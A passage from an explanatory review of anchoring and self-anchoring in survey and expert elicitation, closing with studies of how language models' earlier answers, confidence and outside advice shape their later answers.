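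| Answer at $35 after starting at $20 | no | 42% chance of yes |
| First answer, at $50 | no | 4% chance of yes |
| Answer at $35 after starting at $50 | yes | 42% chance of yes |

In the first model, starting at $20 lowers her valuation to 0.7 × 33 + 0.3 × 20 = $29.10, so she says "no" to $35. Starting at $50 raises her valuation to $38.10, so she says "yes". In the second model, the starting price doesn't change her answer at $35, but it can affect whether she is asked about that price.

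In Herriges and Shogren's model, the first answer is always right, but Hurd and colleagues estimated that errors were largest at the first amount. They warn that their estimates may partly reflect differences between AHEAD and the outside surveys they used to represent people's beliefs. Compared with a model in which the starting amount made no difference, the discrimination model achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement in fit for the spending question, but less than a fifth for the savings question.

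In both models, the respondent's earlier answer affects only which question comes next. In Herriges and Shogren's model, a first price of $20 has the same weight whether the visitor said yes or no to it. If saying "yes" made her feel committed to a high value, the model couldn't represent that, and the estimate of w would reflect some of the effect. A good fit therefore doesn't show that self-anchoring is absent.

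Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring*, applied the shifting model to Stanford students, who could visit the university's health centre free of charge. They asked students whether they would have made their last visit if it had cost $5, $20, $35 or $50, choosing the first price at random, and then raised or lowered the price until the answer changed. They used a version of the model based on logarithms, which prevents negative valuations:

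ln W′ = (1 − w) ln W + w ln b₁

Based on estimates from 883 students, starting at $50 instead of $5 would raise the average value of a visit by more than $7, or about 60%. Averaging over all four starting prices still gave a figure about 9% too high. Random starting prices let researchers measure the bias, but the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues assume only that each person is at least as likely to answer correctly as not, which avoids choosing an exact model. Under this assumption, if 30% of people say they earn less than $25,000, the true share could be anything from 0 to 60%. The upper limit is 60% because at least half of those who really earn less must have said so. If the answers split evenly, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even so, in the HRS earnings data, the bracket answers helped reveal differences between education groups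 that the exact figures alone did not show.

### Saying yes to everything

Some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question, which survey researchers call yes-saying or acquiescence. Bhattacharya and Isen gave some students a yes-or-no version of the first question and others a more neutral version. The yes-or-no wording raised the share who accepted the price by 11.7 percentage points. In Hurd's housing experiment, asking "Would it be $X or more?" gave higher values than asking whether the home was worth less or more than $X.

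Yes-saying can look like anchoring because a single mistaken "yes" can cause a larger error when the starting amount is high. Suppose a household spends $800 a month, and the interviewer asks whether it spends more than a given amount, moving one step at a time through $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000. Whenever the true answer is "no", the respondent has a 10% chance of saying "yes" anyway. If the interviewer starts at $500, the respondent correctly says "yes" and then has a 10% chance of wrongly saying "yes" to $1,000. If the interviewer starts at $5,000, the respondent has three chances to wrongly say "yes" on the way down, so the chance of placing the household above $1,000 is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The higher start gives higher results even though the respondent isn't drawn towards any number.

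Yes-saying could explain much of the AHEAD result for spending. Van Soest and Hurd (2008), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, analysed an experiment that randomly assigned both the starting amount and whether people first got an open question. In a related paper, *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (2004), they concluded that anchoring in the first bracket question plays only a minor role once the model allows for yes-saying.

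Yes-saying can't explain everything. In Hurd's housing experiment, some people got a balanced question that did not invite a yes. Among those who had not already given a figure, the median was about $90,000 when the question started at $50,000 or $100,000, and about $100,000 when it started at $150,000.

### Little effect in the 1998 wealth data

The HRS had switched to balanced questions by 1998, when it randomly assigned every household to a low, middle or high starting amount. Juster and colleagues examined nine kinds of assets and one of debt, separating people who had refused to give a figure from people who didn't know. They compared average amounts between the low and middle starts, and between the middle and high starts. The average rose with the starting amount in 24 of the 40 comparisons and fell in 16, close to an even split. When they tested each category separately, the starting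 amount had a significant effect only for bank accounts and debts. They concluded that the effect of the starting amount was not a major concern for data quality.

But these tests could easily have missed a substantial effect. A few very rich households can greatly change an average, so averages of wealth are imprecise. Among people who didn't know the value of their property, the average was $168,000 with the low start, $206,000 with the middle one and $238,000 with the high one. This 42% rise was not statistically significant. The effect was significant for bank accounts, the category with the most respondents (3,147). Many people who refused to answer probably knew the amount and didn't want to reveal it, so including them may have diluted any anchoring among those who were unsure.

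Juster and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing for the survey's overall wealth figures than for the people who answered in brackets. Only about a third of owners did not give an exact amount, so even a large effect on their answers would be smaller in the total.

### When the model is wrong

A poor statistical model can also make it look as if the starting price affected people's answers. Suppose that most people would pay about $10 to protect a lake and a few would pay more than $100, but the researcher assumes a symmetrical bell curve. Answers from the group asked about prices from $5 to $20 show roughly what most people would pay, while answers from the group asked about $50 to $200 show how many would pay a lot. The curves that best fit the two groups can have different centres even if nobody has anchored.

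In *Implications of Bid Design and Willingness-To-Pay Distribution for Starting Point Bias*, Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper (2011) used simulations to study starting-point bias in double-bounded surveys. A common test for this bias checks whether the estimated value differs significantly between groups given different prices. They found that the test often missed real bias and tended to pick up errors in the assumed distribution of willingness to pay instead. They also found that ignoring even strong anchoring might do little harm to the results if the prices were well balanced and symmetrical.

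This criticism applies less to the main AHEAD comparison. Every version of the questions led to the same brackets, and people were assigned to versions at random, so Hurd and colleagues could compare how often people ended up in each bracket without assuming a shape for the distribution. The starting amount did change the answers. The criticism matters more when researchers use a model to estimate the anchoring weight or what people would have said without an anchor.

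## Eliciting a probability distribution one question at a time

Bracket questions ask about amounts that a household could look up. For future quantities, such as next year's income or next spring's seabird count, interviewers often want the respondent's whole subjective probability distribution. That takes several answers from the same person, and the answers must be consistent. For example, an ecologist estimating the seabird count can't give "below 500" a higher probability than "below 600". Most procedures use the respondent's earlier answers to choose later questions, and some also use them to correct her.

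### Asking for the range first

Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, describe a telephone survey that asked Americans about their household's income over the next 12 months. The interview had four steps:

1. The interviewer asks for the lowest amount that the income could possibly be, and then for the highest.
2. A computer finds the midpoint of these two answers and uses it to pick four neighbouring thresholds from a list of 15, which runs from $5,000 to $150,000.
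3. The interviewer asks for the percent chance that the income will be less than the lowest threshold, then the next one up, and so on.
4. If a probability is smaller than an earlier one, the interviewer points this out.

Suppose a respondent gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000. The midpoint is $35,000, so the thresholds might be $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $40,000. Someone who gives a range of $30,000 to $40,000 has the same midpoint and gets the same four questions. This is sensible because a respondent whose first range is too narrow still has to consider amounts outside it. But if the whole range is too low, the thresholds will be too low.

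The fourth step involves quotation as well as selection. Suppose the first respondent believes the four probabilities are 10, 30, 55 and 80%, but mistakenly says 40% at the first threshold. When she gives her honest answer of 30% at the second, the interviewer tells her that it is lower than her previous answer. If she then raises it to 40%, her answers at both thresholds are wrong. Her four answers are now 40, 40, 55 and 80%, which are coherent, so the data contain no sign of the mistake. If respondents usually fix the later answer, the rule can also only push probabilities up, which makes expected incomes look lower.

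Dominitz and Manski asked for the range mainly because researchers learn more from questions about incomes near those a respondent considers possible. They also cite a 1990 handbook in which Morgan and Henrion recommended asking for the range to *reduce* anchoring. A respondent who expects at least $30,000 might take an opening question about $15,000 as a hint that such an income is reasonable, and then give it too high a probability. Asking for the range first avoids this, but it makes the respondent supply the anchors herself. Her own figures deserve more influence than an arbitrary $15,000, since they come from her beliefs. But she has to produce them before she has thought about any probabilities, and extremes are hard to judge.

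Of the 622 people in the survey, 437 gave usable answers. Dominitz and Manski left out 52 who gave the same probability at all four thresholds. Most of these had said 0% or 100%, which may have been what they believed. The other 15 had repeated some number in between, which could have come from complete self-anchoring or from boredom.

For everyone else, they found the log-normal curve (a bell curve with a long upper tail) that best fitted the four answers. The medians of these curves closely followed the household's income in the previous year, rising by about $900 for every extra $1,000. This is good evidence that the method gets the centre of the distribution roughly right, but weaker evidence about the spread, which self-anchoring could distort without moving the centre. Since everyone gave a range first, the survey can't show how the results would have differed if they hadn't.

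### Bisection against fixed values

Dominitz and Manski fixed the amounts and asked for probabilities, whereas bisection fixes the probabilities and asks for amounts. After finding the median, the interviewer splits the range on each side of it to get the quartiles, so the median is an endpoint in both later searches. If the researcher chooses the amounts in advance, earlier answers don't affect later questions, although the respondent may still remember those answers.

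This suggests that fixed values should give better results, but the evidence is mixed and the differences are small. Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992), in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, tested both methods on scientists and engineers who were training to assess the risks of nuclear power stations, asking them for distributions of quantities from an almanac. The methods performed similarly, though bisection was slightly better calibrated. Earlier studies had strongly favoured fixed values, and Hora and colleagues think the difference could come from how each study obtained the endpoints of the distribution. If so, the first numbers in the chain may matter more than the method that follows.

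In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared fixing the probability with fixing the value. The first method held a probability constant on a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents the chance of winning, and looked for the matching value. The second held a value constant and looked for the matching probability. Fixing the value had a slight but consistent advantage. Participants' estimates were more accurate and more often in a coherent order, and participants finished slightly faster. Most also preferred this method.

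Neither comparison measures self-anchoring, because the methods also differ in difficulty. People may find it easier to judge the chance of a given amount than to think of an amount with a given chance, and this difference could outweigh any harm or benefit from using their earlier answers.

### Splitting a range into equally likely parts

The New York Fed, the European Central Bank and others ask households how likely it is that inflation will be in each of several ranges, or "bins", such as 2 to 4%. Many people find this difficult, and the choice of bins affects the answers. *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations* (Kieren, Goldfayn-Frank and Trautmann, 2024) proposes a chain of simpler questions that don't ask for probabilities at all.

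The respondent first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates they think possible, which are 0 and 20% in one example. The computer then searches for the median by bisection. The respondent judges whether inflation is more likely to be between 0 and 10% or between 10 and 20%. If they choose the upper range, they next compare 0 to 15% with 15 to 20%. The search stops when the remaining range is less than 1.5 percentage points wide. The computer records the midpoint of that range as the median, then repeats the process on each side of it.

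| Looking for | Range to search | Dividing points tried | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 to 20% | 10, 15, 12.5, 11.25 | 11.9% |
| Lower quartile | 0 to 11.9% | 5.9, 8.9, 7.4 | 6.7% |
| Upper quartile | 11.9 to 20% | 15.9, 13.9, 12.9 | 12.4% |

Kieren and colleagues point out that respondents can't anchor on the researcher's numbers, because the method doesn't supply any. But every number in the table depends on the respondent's earlier answers. Someone with the same beliefs who gave a maximum of 30% would have started at 15%.

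An error in the median also carries over to the quartiles. Suppose the ecologist's beliefs about the seabird count follow a bell curve with a median of 620 and a standard deviation of 150. She answers one question wrongly, which leads the interviewer to record a median of 550, but she makes no further mistakes.

| | Her belief | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 519 | 471 |
| Median | 620 | 550 |
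| Upper quartile | 721 | 682 |

She thinks there is only about a 32% chance that the value is below 550. When she splits that range into two equally likely parts, about 16% falls below the dividing point, but the interviewer thinks 25% does. Splitting the range above 550 causes the same kind of error. The whole distribution shifts downwards, but the error is hard to notice because the width is nearly right.

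Kieren and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest searching more precisely for the earlier percentiles and letting people say that two ranges are equally likely. The second suggestion should help, because people who can't tell the ranges apart would otherwise have to guess. Greater precision reduces rounding error, but it can't recover a median that an earlier mistake has ruled out.

Two surveys tested the method, one of 811 people in the United Kingdom in September 2023 and one of 4,018 in the United States in November 2024. Respondents found it about as easy to use as bins and, in the American survey, finished slightly faster. The British survey also tried bins that the computer placed around each respondent's forecast. All groups gave this single-figure forecast before answering the questions about the distribution.

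| British survey | Chained splits | Fixed bins | Bins around own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected inflation | 6.2% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Average uncertainty | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Correlation with own forecast | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Kieren and colleagues treat a high correlation with the forecast as a sign of quality, but it could equally be a sign of self-anchoring. People who have just typed "6%" may choose a lowest and highest rate on either side of 6, and the method then searches only between them. The correlation was highest for the bins around the forecast, where the earlier answer determined the response scale. The computer assigned people to methods at random, so the methods caused the differences between the columns, but the correlation can't show which method came closer to what people believed.

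The low uncertainty could mean that chained splits avoided a tendency to spread probability over whatever bins are on the screen, or that they produced ranges that are too narrow.

In another, more informative check, the computer calculated the median implied by each respondent's answers and asked whether inflation was about equally likely to be above or below it. After chained splits, 60% agreed, compared with 58% after fixed bins. About 20% thought inflation would be higher and about 20% lower. So the medians were not clearly too high or too low overall, but two in five people rejected a median derived from their own answers, even though it was easy to agree.

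### Does a best guess narrow the range?

In SHELF and IDEA, two widely used protocols for expert panels, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, partly to stop them anchoring on the guess. Experiments have given this practice little support.

Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, review conflicting results on whether giving a best guess first narrows the range that follows. A 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg found that it did, as anchoring predicts. Block and Harper had found the opposite in 1991, as did several later studies. One proposed explanation was that experts and novices react differently.

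Bruza and colleagues thought that round numbers might be responsible. A novice who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200 if asked only for a range. If the interviewer first asks for a best guess, the novice might say 100 and then give a range of 0 to 200, so that it extends to either side of the guess. An expert who thinks in smaller units can give a narrower range around the best guess, so any anchoring should be visible.

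In Adelaide, 307 psychology students answered 20 questions about Australian football and 20 about general knowledge. All gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer, and about half gave a best guess first. The table shows the average width of the ranges as a percentage of the true value, after trimming extreme results.

| | Range only | Best guess first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, high expertise | 4.1% | 7.4% | 80% |
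| Football, low expertise | 11.0% | 17.6% | 60% |
| General knowledge, high expertise | 10.9% | 15.0% | 38% |
| General knowledge, low expertise | 15.7% | 26.5% | 69% |

A best guess widened the ranges in every group, including the two that should have shown anchoring. Bruza and colleagues conclude that the best guess affected novices more. This is doubtful because the standard test found no difference between experts and novices, and they got a significant result only from a test they designed after seeing the data. Their conclusion also depends on measuring the increase in absolute terms, since for football the more expert students' ranges grew by a larger *proportion*. "High expertise" here meant students who thought they knew at least as much about football as half of all Australians, so the results may not apply to professional geologists or ecologists.

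Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, found no effect of question order in either direction. They ran three online experiments with 550 people in the final samples. Each person answered 18 questions about percentages, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. One group gave a best guess first, then the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the truth lay between them. The other group gave the best guess last.

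In the three experiments, ranges averaged 42, 44 and 39 points wide when the best guess came first, and 43, 41 and 42 points wide when it came last. None of these differences was significant. Mandel and colleagues also stretched or shrank each range to match a confidence of 80%. These adjusted ranges contained the truth only 65%, 67% and 62% of the time, and the order again made no significant difference. People who had not yet given a best guess were overconfident too, so stating one can't be the main reason for the overconfidence in these experiments.

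Because the instructions listed all four questions at the start, people in the second group may still have thought of a best guess and built the range around it. The experiments test whether *stating* a guess matters, which is the part an interviewer controls, but they are a weaker test of whether people adjust from a guess. Mandel and colleagues also discarded any set of answers in which the best guess fell outside the range. This rule and missing answers removed more than a third of the people who had passed the other checks, and some of those removed may have been the people least influenced by their earlier answers.

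Asking for the best guess last seems to have made it slightly more accurate, perhaps because thinking about high and low values first reminded people of more facts. Mandel and colleagues stress that the effect was significant in only one of nine tests, but the best guess was more accurate in all nine. Overall, the average error was between 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points smaller, on errors of about 21 points.

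It is harder to say why giving a best guess widened ranges in Adelaide but not in these experiments. The round-number explanation would fit, since Mandel and colleagues' participants used a slider that ran from 0 to 100% and could choose 37 as easily as 40, but the studies also differed in many other ways that could explain the result.

The two ends of a range may affect each other more than a best guess affects either. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which some people gave both ends of a range and others gave only the lower or only the upper end. Combining the single ends produced a wider range than people gave when asked for both. We would expect this if the first end pulls the second towards it, but it may also be that people think of more facts when they consider each end separately.

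In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes a small exercise that shows how much the first bound can matter. He asked people on a course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the ride wouldn't exceed, while others started with a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. They then moved up or down from that figure to give the other bound, so the time they gave for "95% sure" depended on which question came first. One way to avoid choosing an order is to have people pick between pairs of values, as More-or-Less Elicitation does, instead of asking for a guess or a range.

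### Even splits and carryover

When an interviewer asks for probabilities, the list of possible answers can also act as an anchor. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* shows that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever events the researcher lists. It suggests that people start by treating the events as equally likely and then adjust. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people gave probabilities for how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. "Less than 60" got an average of 7.7% as a single category, but a total of 10.4% when he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50". The sample was small, but the result fits the general pattern.

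A researcher can estimate the strength of this bias by asking overlapping questions. Suppose that the ecologist gives the count a 10% chance of being below 500 and a 20% chance of being between 500 and 600, and therefore a 30% chance of being below 600. Each question asks whether something will happen or not, so an even split is 50%. If the even split has a weight of 0.2, she will give these answers:

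- below 500: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18%
- 500 to 600: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%
- below 600: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34%

The first two answers add up to 44%, which is 10 points more than the third. Her beliefs do add up, so the excess comes only from the even split, which counts twice in the total of the first two answers and once in the third. The excess is therefore the weight times 50, so the weight is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar mixture of what a person knows and an initial belief that all the events are equally likely.

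This calculation fails if she remembers her earlier answers. When asked about "below 600", she may add 18 and 26 and say 44%. The excess then disappears, so the even split seems to have no effect on her, even though all three of her answers are too high.

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, developed a model that allows for this. It includes two kinds of carryover from earlier answers. In previous-response carryover, people say something close to the last number they gave. In logical carryover, they calculate what their earlier answers imply. The reported probability is

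w₁ × belief + w₂ × even split + w₃ × previous answer + w₄ × implied answer

plus a random error, where the four weights add up to 1. The table applies this to the ecologist's third answer, with invented weights.

| Influence | Value | Weight (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 30% | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Her previous answer | 26% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Sum of her two earlier answers | 44% | 0.2 | 8.8 |
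| **Reported probability** | | | **36.4%** |

The excess is now 44 − 36.4 = 7.6 points, so a researcher who ignored carryover would estimate the weight of the even split at about 0.15, when it is 0.2. Carryover has also moved the respondent's answer further from her belief, from 34% to 36.4%, while making her answers more consistent with each other.

Repeating 26% for a different question is hard to justify. Adding 18 and 26 is more reasonable, because the arithmetic is correct and an interviewer like Dominitz and Manski's would insist on something similar. The respondent's mistake there is to treat her first two answers as settled when the third question could have shown her that they were too high.

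Prava and colleagues know neither the beliefs nor the weights, so they ask about the same quantity with several different sets of categories, then find the beliefs and weights that together fit the answers best. They applied the model to two data sets, which a project report reproduced on Grantome describes as answers from students and from a broader group of people in an online survey. The even split and carryover both affected most questions and most people.

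The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page or separate pages. Both choices affect how easily people can see or recall their earlier answers. A careful design reduced the biases but did not remove them, so Prava and colleagues recommend using the model to correct the answers afterwards. The correction depends on how accurate the model is, because the "beliefs" it recovers are the values that make its equation fit. Researchers can safely use the correction to check whether a decision would change if the probabilities were less biased, but replacing an expert's stated probabilities with the corrected ones would be riskier.

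The tendency to split probability evenly may also have affected Dominitz and Manski's results. Their thresholds are $5,000 apart up to $40,000, then $10,000 apart up to $80,000, and further apart above that. If people spread their probabilities too evenly over the thresholds, those with higher incomes will seem more uncertain simply because their thresholds are further apart. Dominitz and Manski did find that uncertainty rose with income. The typical gap between a respondent's quartiles was $6,700 for people with a median of $20,000 and $11,700 for those with a median of $60,000. Richer households may well be less certain in dollar terms, but some of this difference could come from the spacing of the thresholds.

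### Second rounds in expert panels

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts on a Delphi panel answer a questionnaire privately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and then answer the same questions again. IDEA also has two private rounds, with a discussion in between. Panels like these deliberately keep each expert's first answer in view, because in the second round the experts decide whether to change their answers.

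Suppose the ecologist joins a panel and first estimates 950 pairs. After reading the others' reasons, she would say 650 if she were starting afresh, but her first answer has an anchoring weight of 0.3, so she writes 650 + 0.3 × (950 − 650) = 740. The organiser sees that she has moved most of the way towards her colleagues. The remaining gap of 90 pairs could be due to self-anchoring, or she could know something about the island that they don't.

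Agreement in the second round is also weak evidence that the panel has learned anything. Suppose three experts estimate 400, 600 and 950 pairs, which average 650. If each then moves 40% of the way towards that average, the new estimates are 500, 620 and 830. The range has shrunk from 550 to 330, but the average is still 650. The average improves only if the experts who were furthest from the truth move more than the others.

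Self-anchoring does the most harm when it keeps those experts from fully correcting their answers. Perhaps the third expert estimated 950 because she was counting birds instead of pairs, and she learns from the summary that she should have said 475. If the other two don't change their answers, the average should fall to about 492. But if she gives her first answer a weight of 0.3, she says 618 and the average falls only to 539.

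An organiser could measure part of this effect by showing only half of the experts, chosen at random, their own first estimates. But hiding the first estimates from everyone might make the panel less accurate. O'Hagan warns that in group discussions junior experts may defer to senior ones, and that groups can reach an overconfident consensus. A junior ecologist who has already written down 400 may find it easier to resist a professor's 900. If the professor is wrong, the junior's anchoring on their own first estimate makes the panel more accurate.

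## How a language model's earlier answer affects its next one

A language model's earlier answer can affect its next one only through the context, so researchers can measure the effect by deleting that answer and rerunning the rest of the conversation. They can't do this with a human expert, who would still remember her first estimate if it were hidden.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every possible token using all the text in its context, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The context includes the model's earlier replies, which markers separate from the user's messages. The model processes both in the same way, so an earlier answer can change the scores for the next one even if nobody mentions it.

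Researchers can also use the scores to measure a model's confidence without adding anything to its context. When the model chooses between "a" and "b", they can read its scores for both options. An ecologist who says she is 70% sure, by contrast, will remember saying so and may try to be consistent later.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used both of these advantages to study when models change their minds. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In the first turn, it chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and was right about three-quarters of the time. In the second turn, it received advice from another language model and gave a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

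- They left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was also just "xx".
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100%.

The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations.

To measure confidence in option a, the researchers took the scores for the two options, *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ, and calculated

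confidence = exp(*x*ₐ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(*x*ₐ ÷ T) + exp(*x*ᵦ ÷ T)]

With T = 1, the results were too extreme. The researchers used T = 3.3, which gave the best match between confidence and accuracy on a separate set of questions. If option a scores 6.6 points more than option b, raising T from 1 to 3.3 lowers the confidence in option a from 99.9% to 88%.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between types of advice.

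| Advice | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% (implied by the averages) | 0% |
| Agreed with first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagreed with first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| **Average** | **32.5%** | **13.1%** |

The cases without advice are the clearest test. When its earlier answer was hidden, Gemma sometimes gave a different one because it picks tokens at random and the second prompt was worded differently. When the answer was visible, Gemma never changed it in 12,000 attempts.

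Gemma lost little accuracy by sticking to its first answer, since a fresh one would probably have been right about as often. The problem was overconfidence. With no advice, an ideal reasoner would have kept its initial confidence. On average, Gemma did so almost exactly when its answer was hidden, but it was 21 percentage points too confident when its answer was visible. The visible answer added no evidence, because Gemma had produced it from the same question. It also didn't summarize careful work that Gemma could no longer see, since Gemma had answered in a single line without reasoning. This is therefore good evidence of self-anchoring.

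### Does the model just copy?

Gemma might have been copying its first answer instead of answering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, a task Gemma always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it wasn't simply copying. But it's easy to check whether a number is even, and Gemma may copy more when it is less confident. It also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, although the advice may explain some of these.

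Another possibility is that models rely more on text in their context than on facts they learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier one (17.2% of the time) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

By contrast, when the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, an insignificant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive to be consistent with oneself, and not from anchoring on any earlier answer. That conclusion may be too strong, because the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore the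 other model's answer. But the experiment does show that the effect depends on what the model is told about the answer's source.

Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, and then asking for the model's confidence, reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%. Whether text is presented as the model's or the user's could therefore also matter when a model rates its own actions, or when its answers accumulate over a long conversation.

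### Giving too much weight to disagreement

Although Gemma was reluctant to abandon an answer that it could see, it gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it. Suppose that a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability *r* disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would leave Gemma about 37% confident, so it would switch answers.

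An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma usually switched at much higher levels of confidence.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the strangest, because an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions does no better than chance.

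When the advice agreed with Gemma's hidden answer, its confidence rose by only 1.1 times as much as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this rules out simple sycophancy, which should exaggerate the effect of agreement too. But part of the difference between agreement and disagreement could come from how they measured it, since confidence of 80% can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose a model treats a 70% accurate adviser as 89% accurate. Starting from 80%, the same mistake would make its confidence fall 2.8 times as far as it should after disagreement but rise only 1.6 times as far as it should after agreement.

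The two biases can partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma was 30 points underconfident in that answer if it was hidden, but only 9 points overconfident if it was visible. Deleting an earlier answer removes self-anchoring, but it can also make the model more sensitive to the rest of the prompt.

### Other models

Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency to keep a visible answer in three other models. They gave OpenAI's models harder questions to keep their accuracy below 80%.

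| | Average drop in changes of mind when answer shown | Changed after disagreement, hidden | Changed after disagreement, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time when it could see that answer and 35.2% when the answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer almost equally often whether or not it could see it. The o1-preview result is harder to interpret because that model reasons before it answers. Its first answer may have summarised useful reasoning that was missing from the second prompt, which would justify some of its tendency to keep that answer. A small DeepSeek model did not follow advice sensibly, changing its answer more often when the adviser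 agreed with it.

Kumaran and colleagues published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the size of the effect may be different today.

### Evidence from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, but neither compared showing a model its earlier answer with hiding it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models a question and then asked how confident they were. In a separate step, each model saw its answer and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The eight models included Gemma 4 31B and four that reason before answering, such as Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini Flash 3.

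A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured both predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In models that did not reason, the typical gap between the two was 0.13 when they chose from labelled confidence levels and 0.20 when they gave a number. The gap was 0.02 for confidence calculated from the models' scores. An interviewer who asks a model how sure it is may therefore mostly learn how likely it is to keep its answer.

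This link between confidence and commitment may not be self-anchoring. In two Gemma models, the internal state just after the answer predicted the later decision, before any mention of saying "I don't know". The same state could make the model both report high confidence and stand by its answer, without either influencing the other.

Armstrong tested the effect of the first answer directly by writing "Yes" or "No" in the model's place. This changed the probability that the model would answer "Yes" to a different question about the same thing. The average change was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models and 71 points in the remaining one, a very small model.

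A first "Yes" often made a second "Yes" less likely. This can be reasonable, since someone who says chess is a sport has a reason to deny it is mainly a hobby. But the logic of the questions doesn't explain why the direction varied so much between models. In Mistral 7B, "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely for 93% of question pairs before the model was trained as an assistant and 48% afterward. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the figure was 12% when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the public and 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant. A single anchoring weight can't describe such a model, because the same earlier answer can have opposite effects under different instructions.

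### Numbers from outside

Other studies of anchoring in language models use numbers that someone else supplies. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), gave models questions along with figures from supposed experts. The answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved towards these figures even when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step or to ignore the expert. But an expert's opinion is normally evidence about the right answer, so this doesn't show that an arbitrary number would also influence the models.

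Anchoring can also change a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small models that were already old, including GPT-2, by calculating the probability each gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 after a low anchor and after a high one. The high anchor usually gave a higher average, though the size of the difference varied a lot between models.

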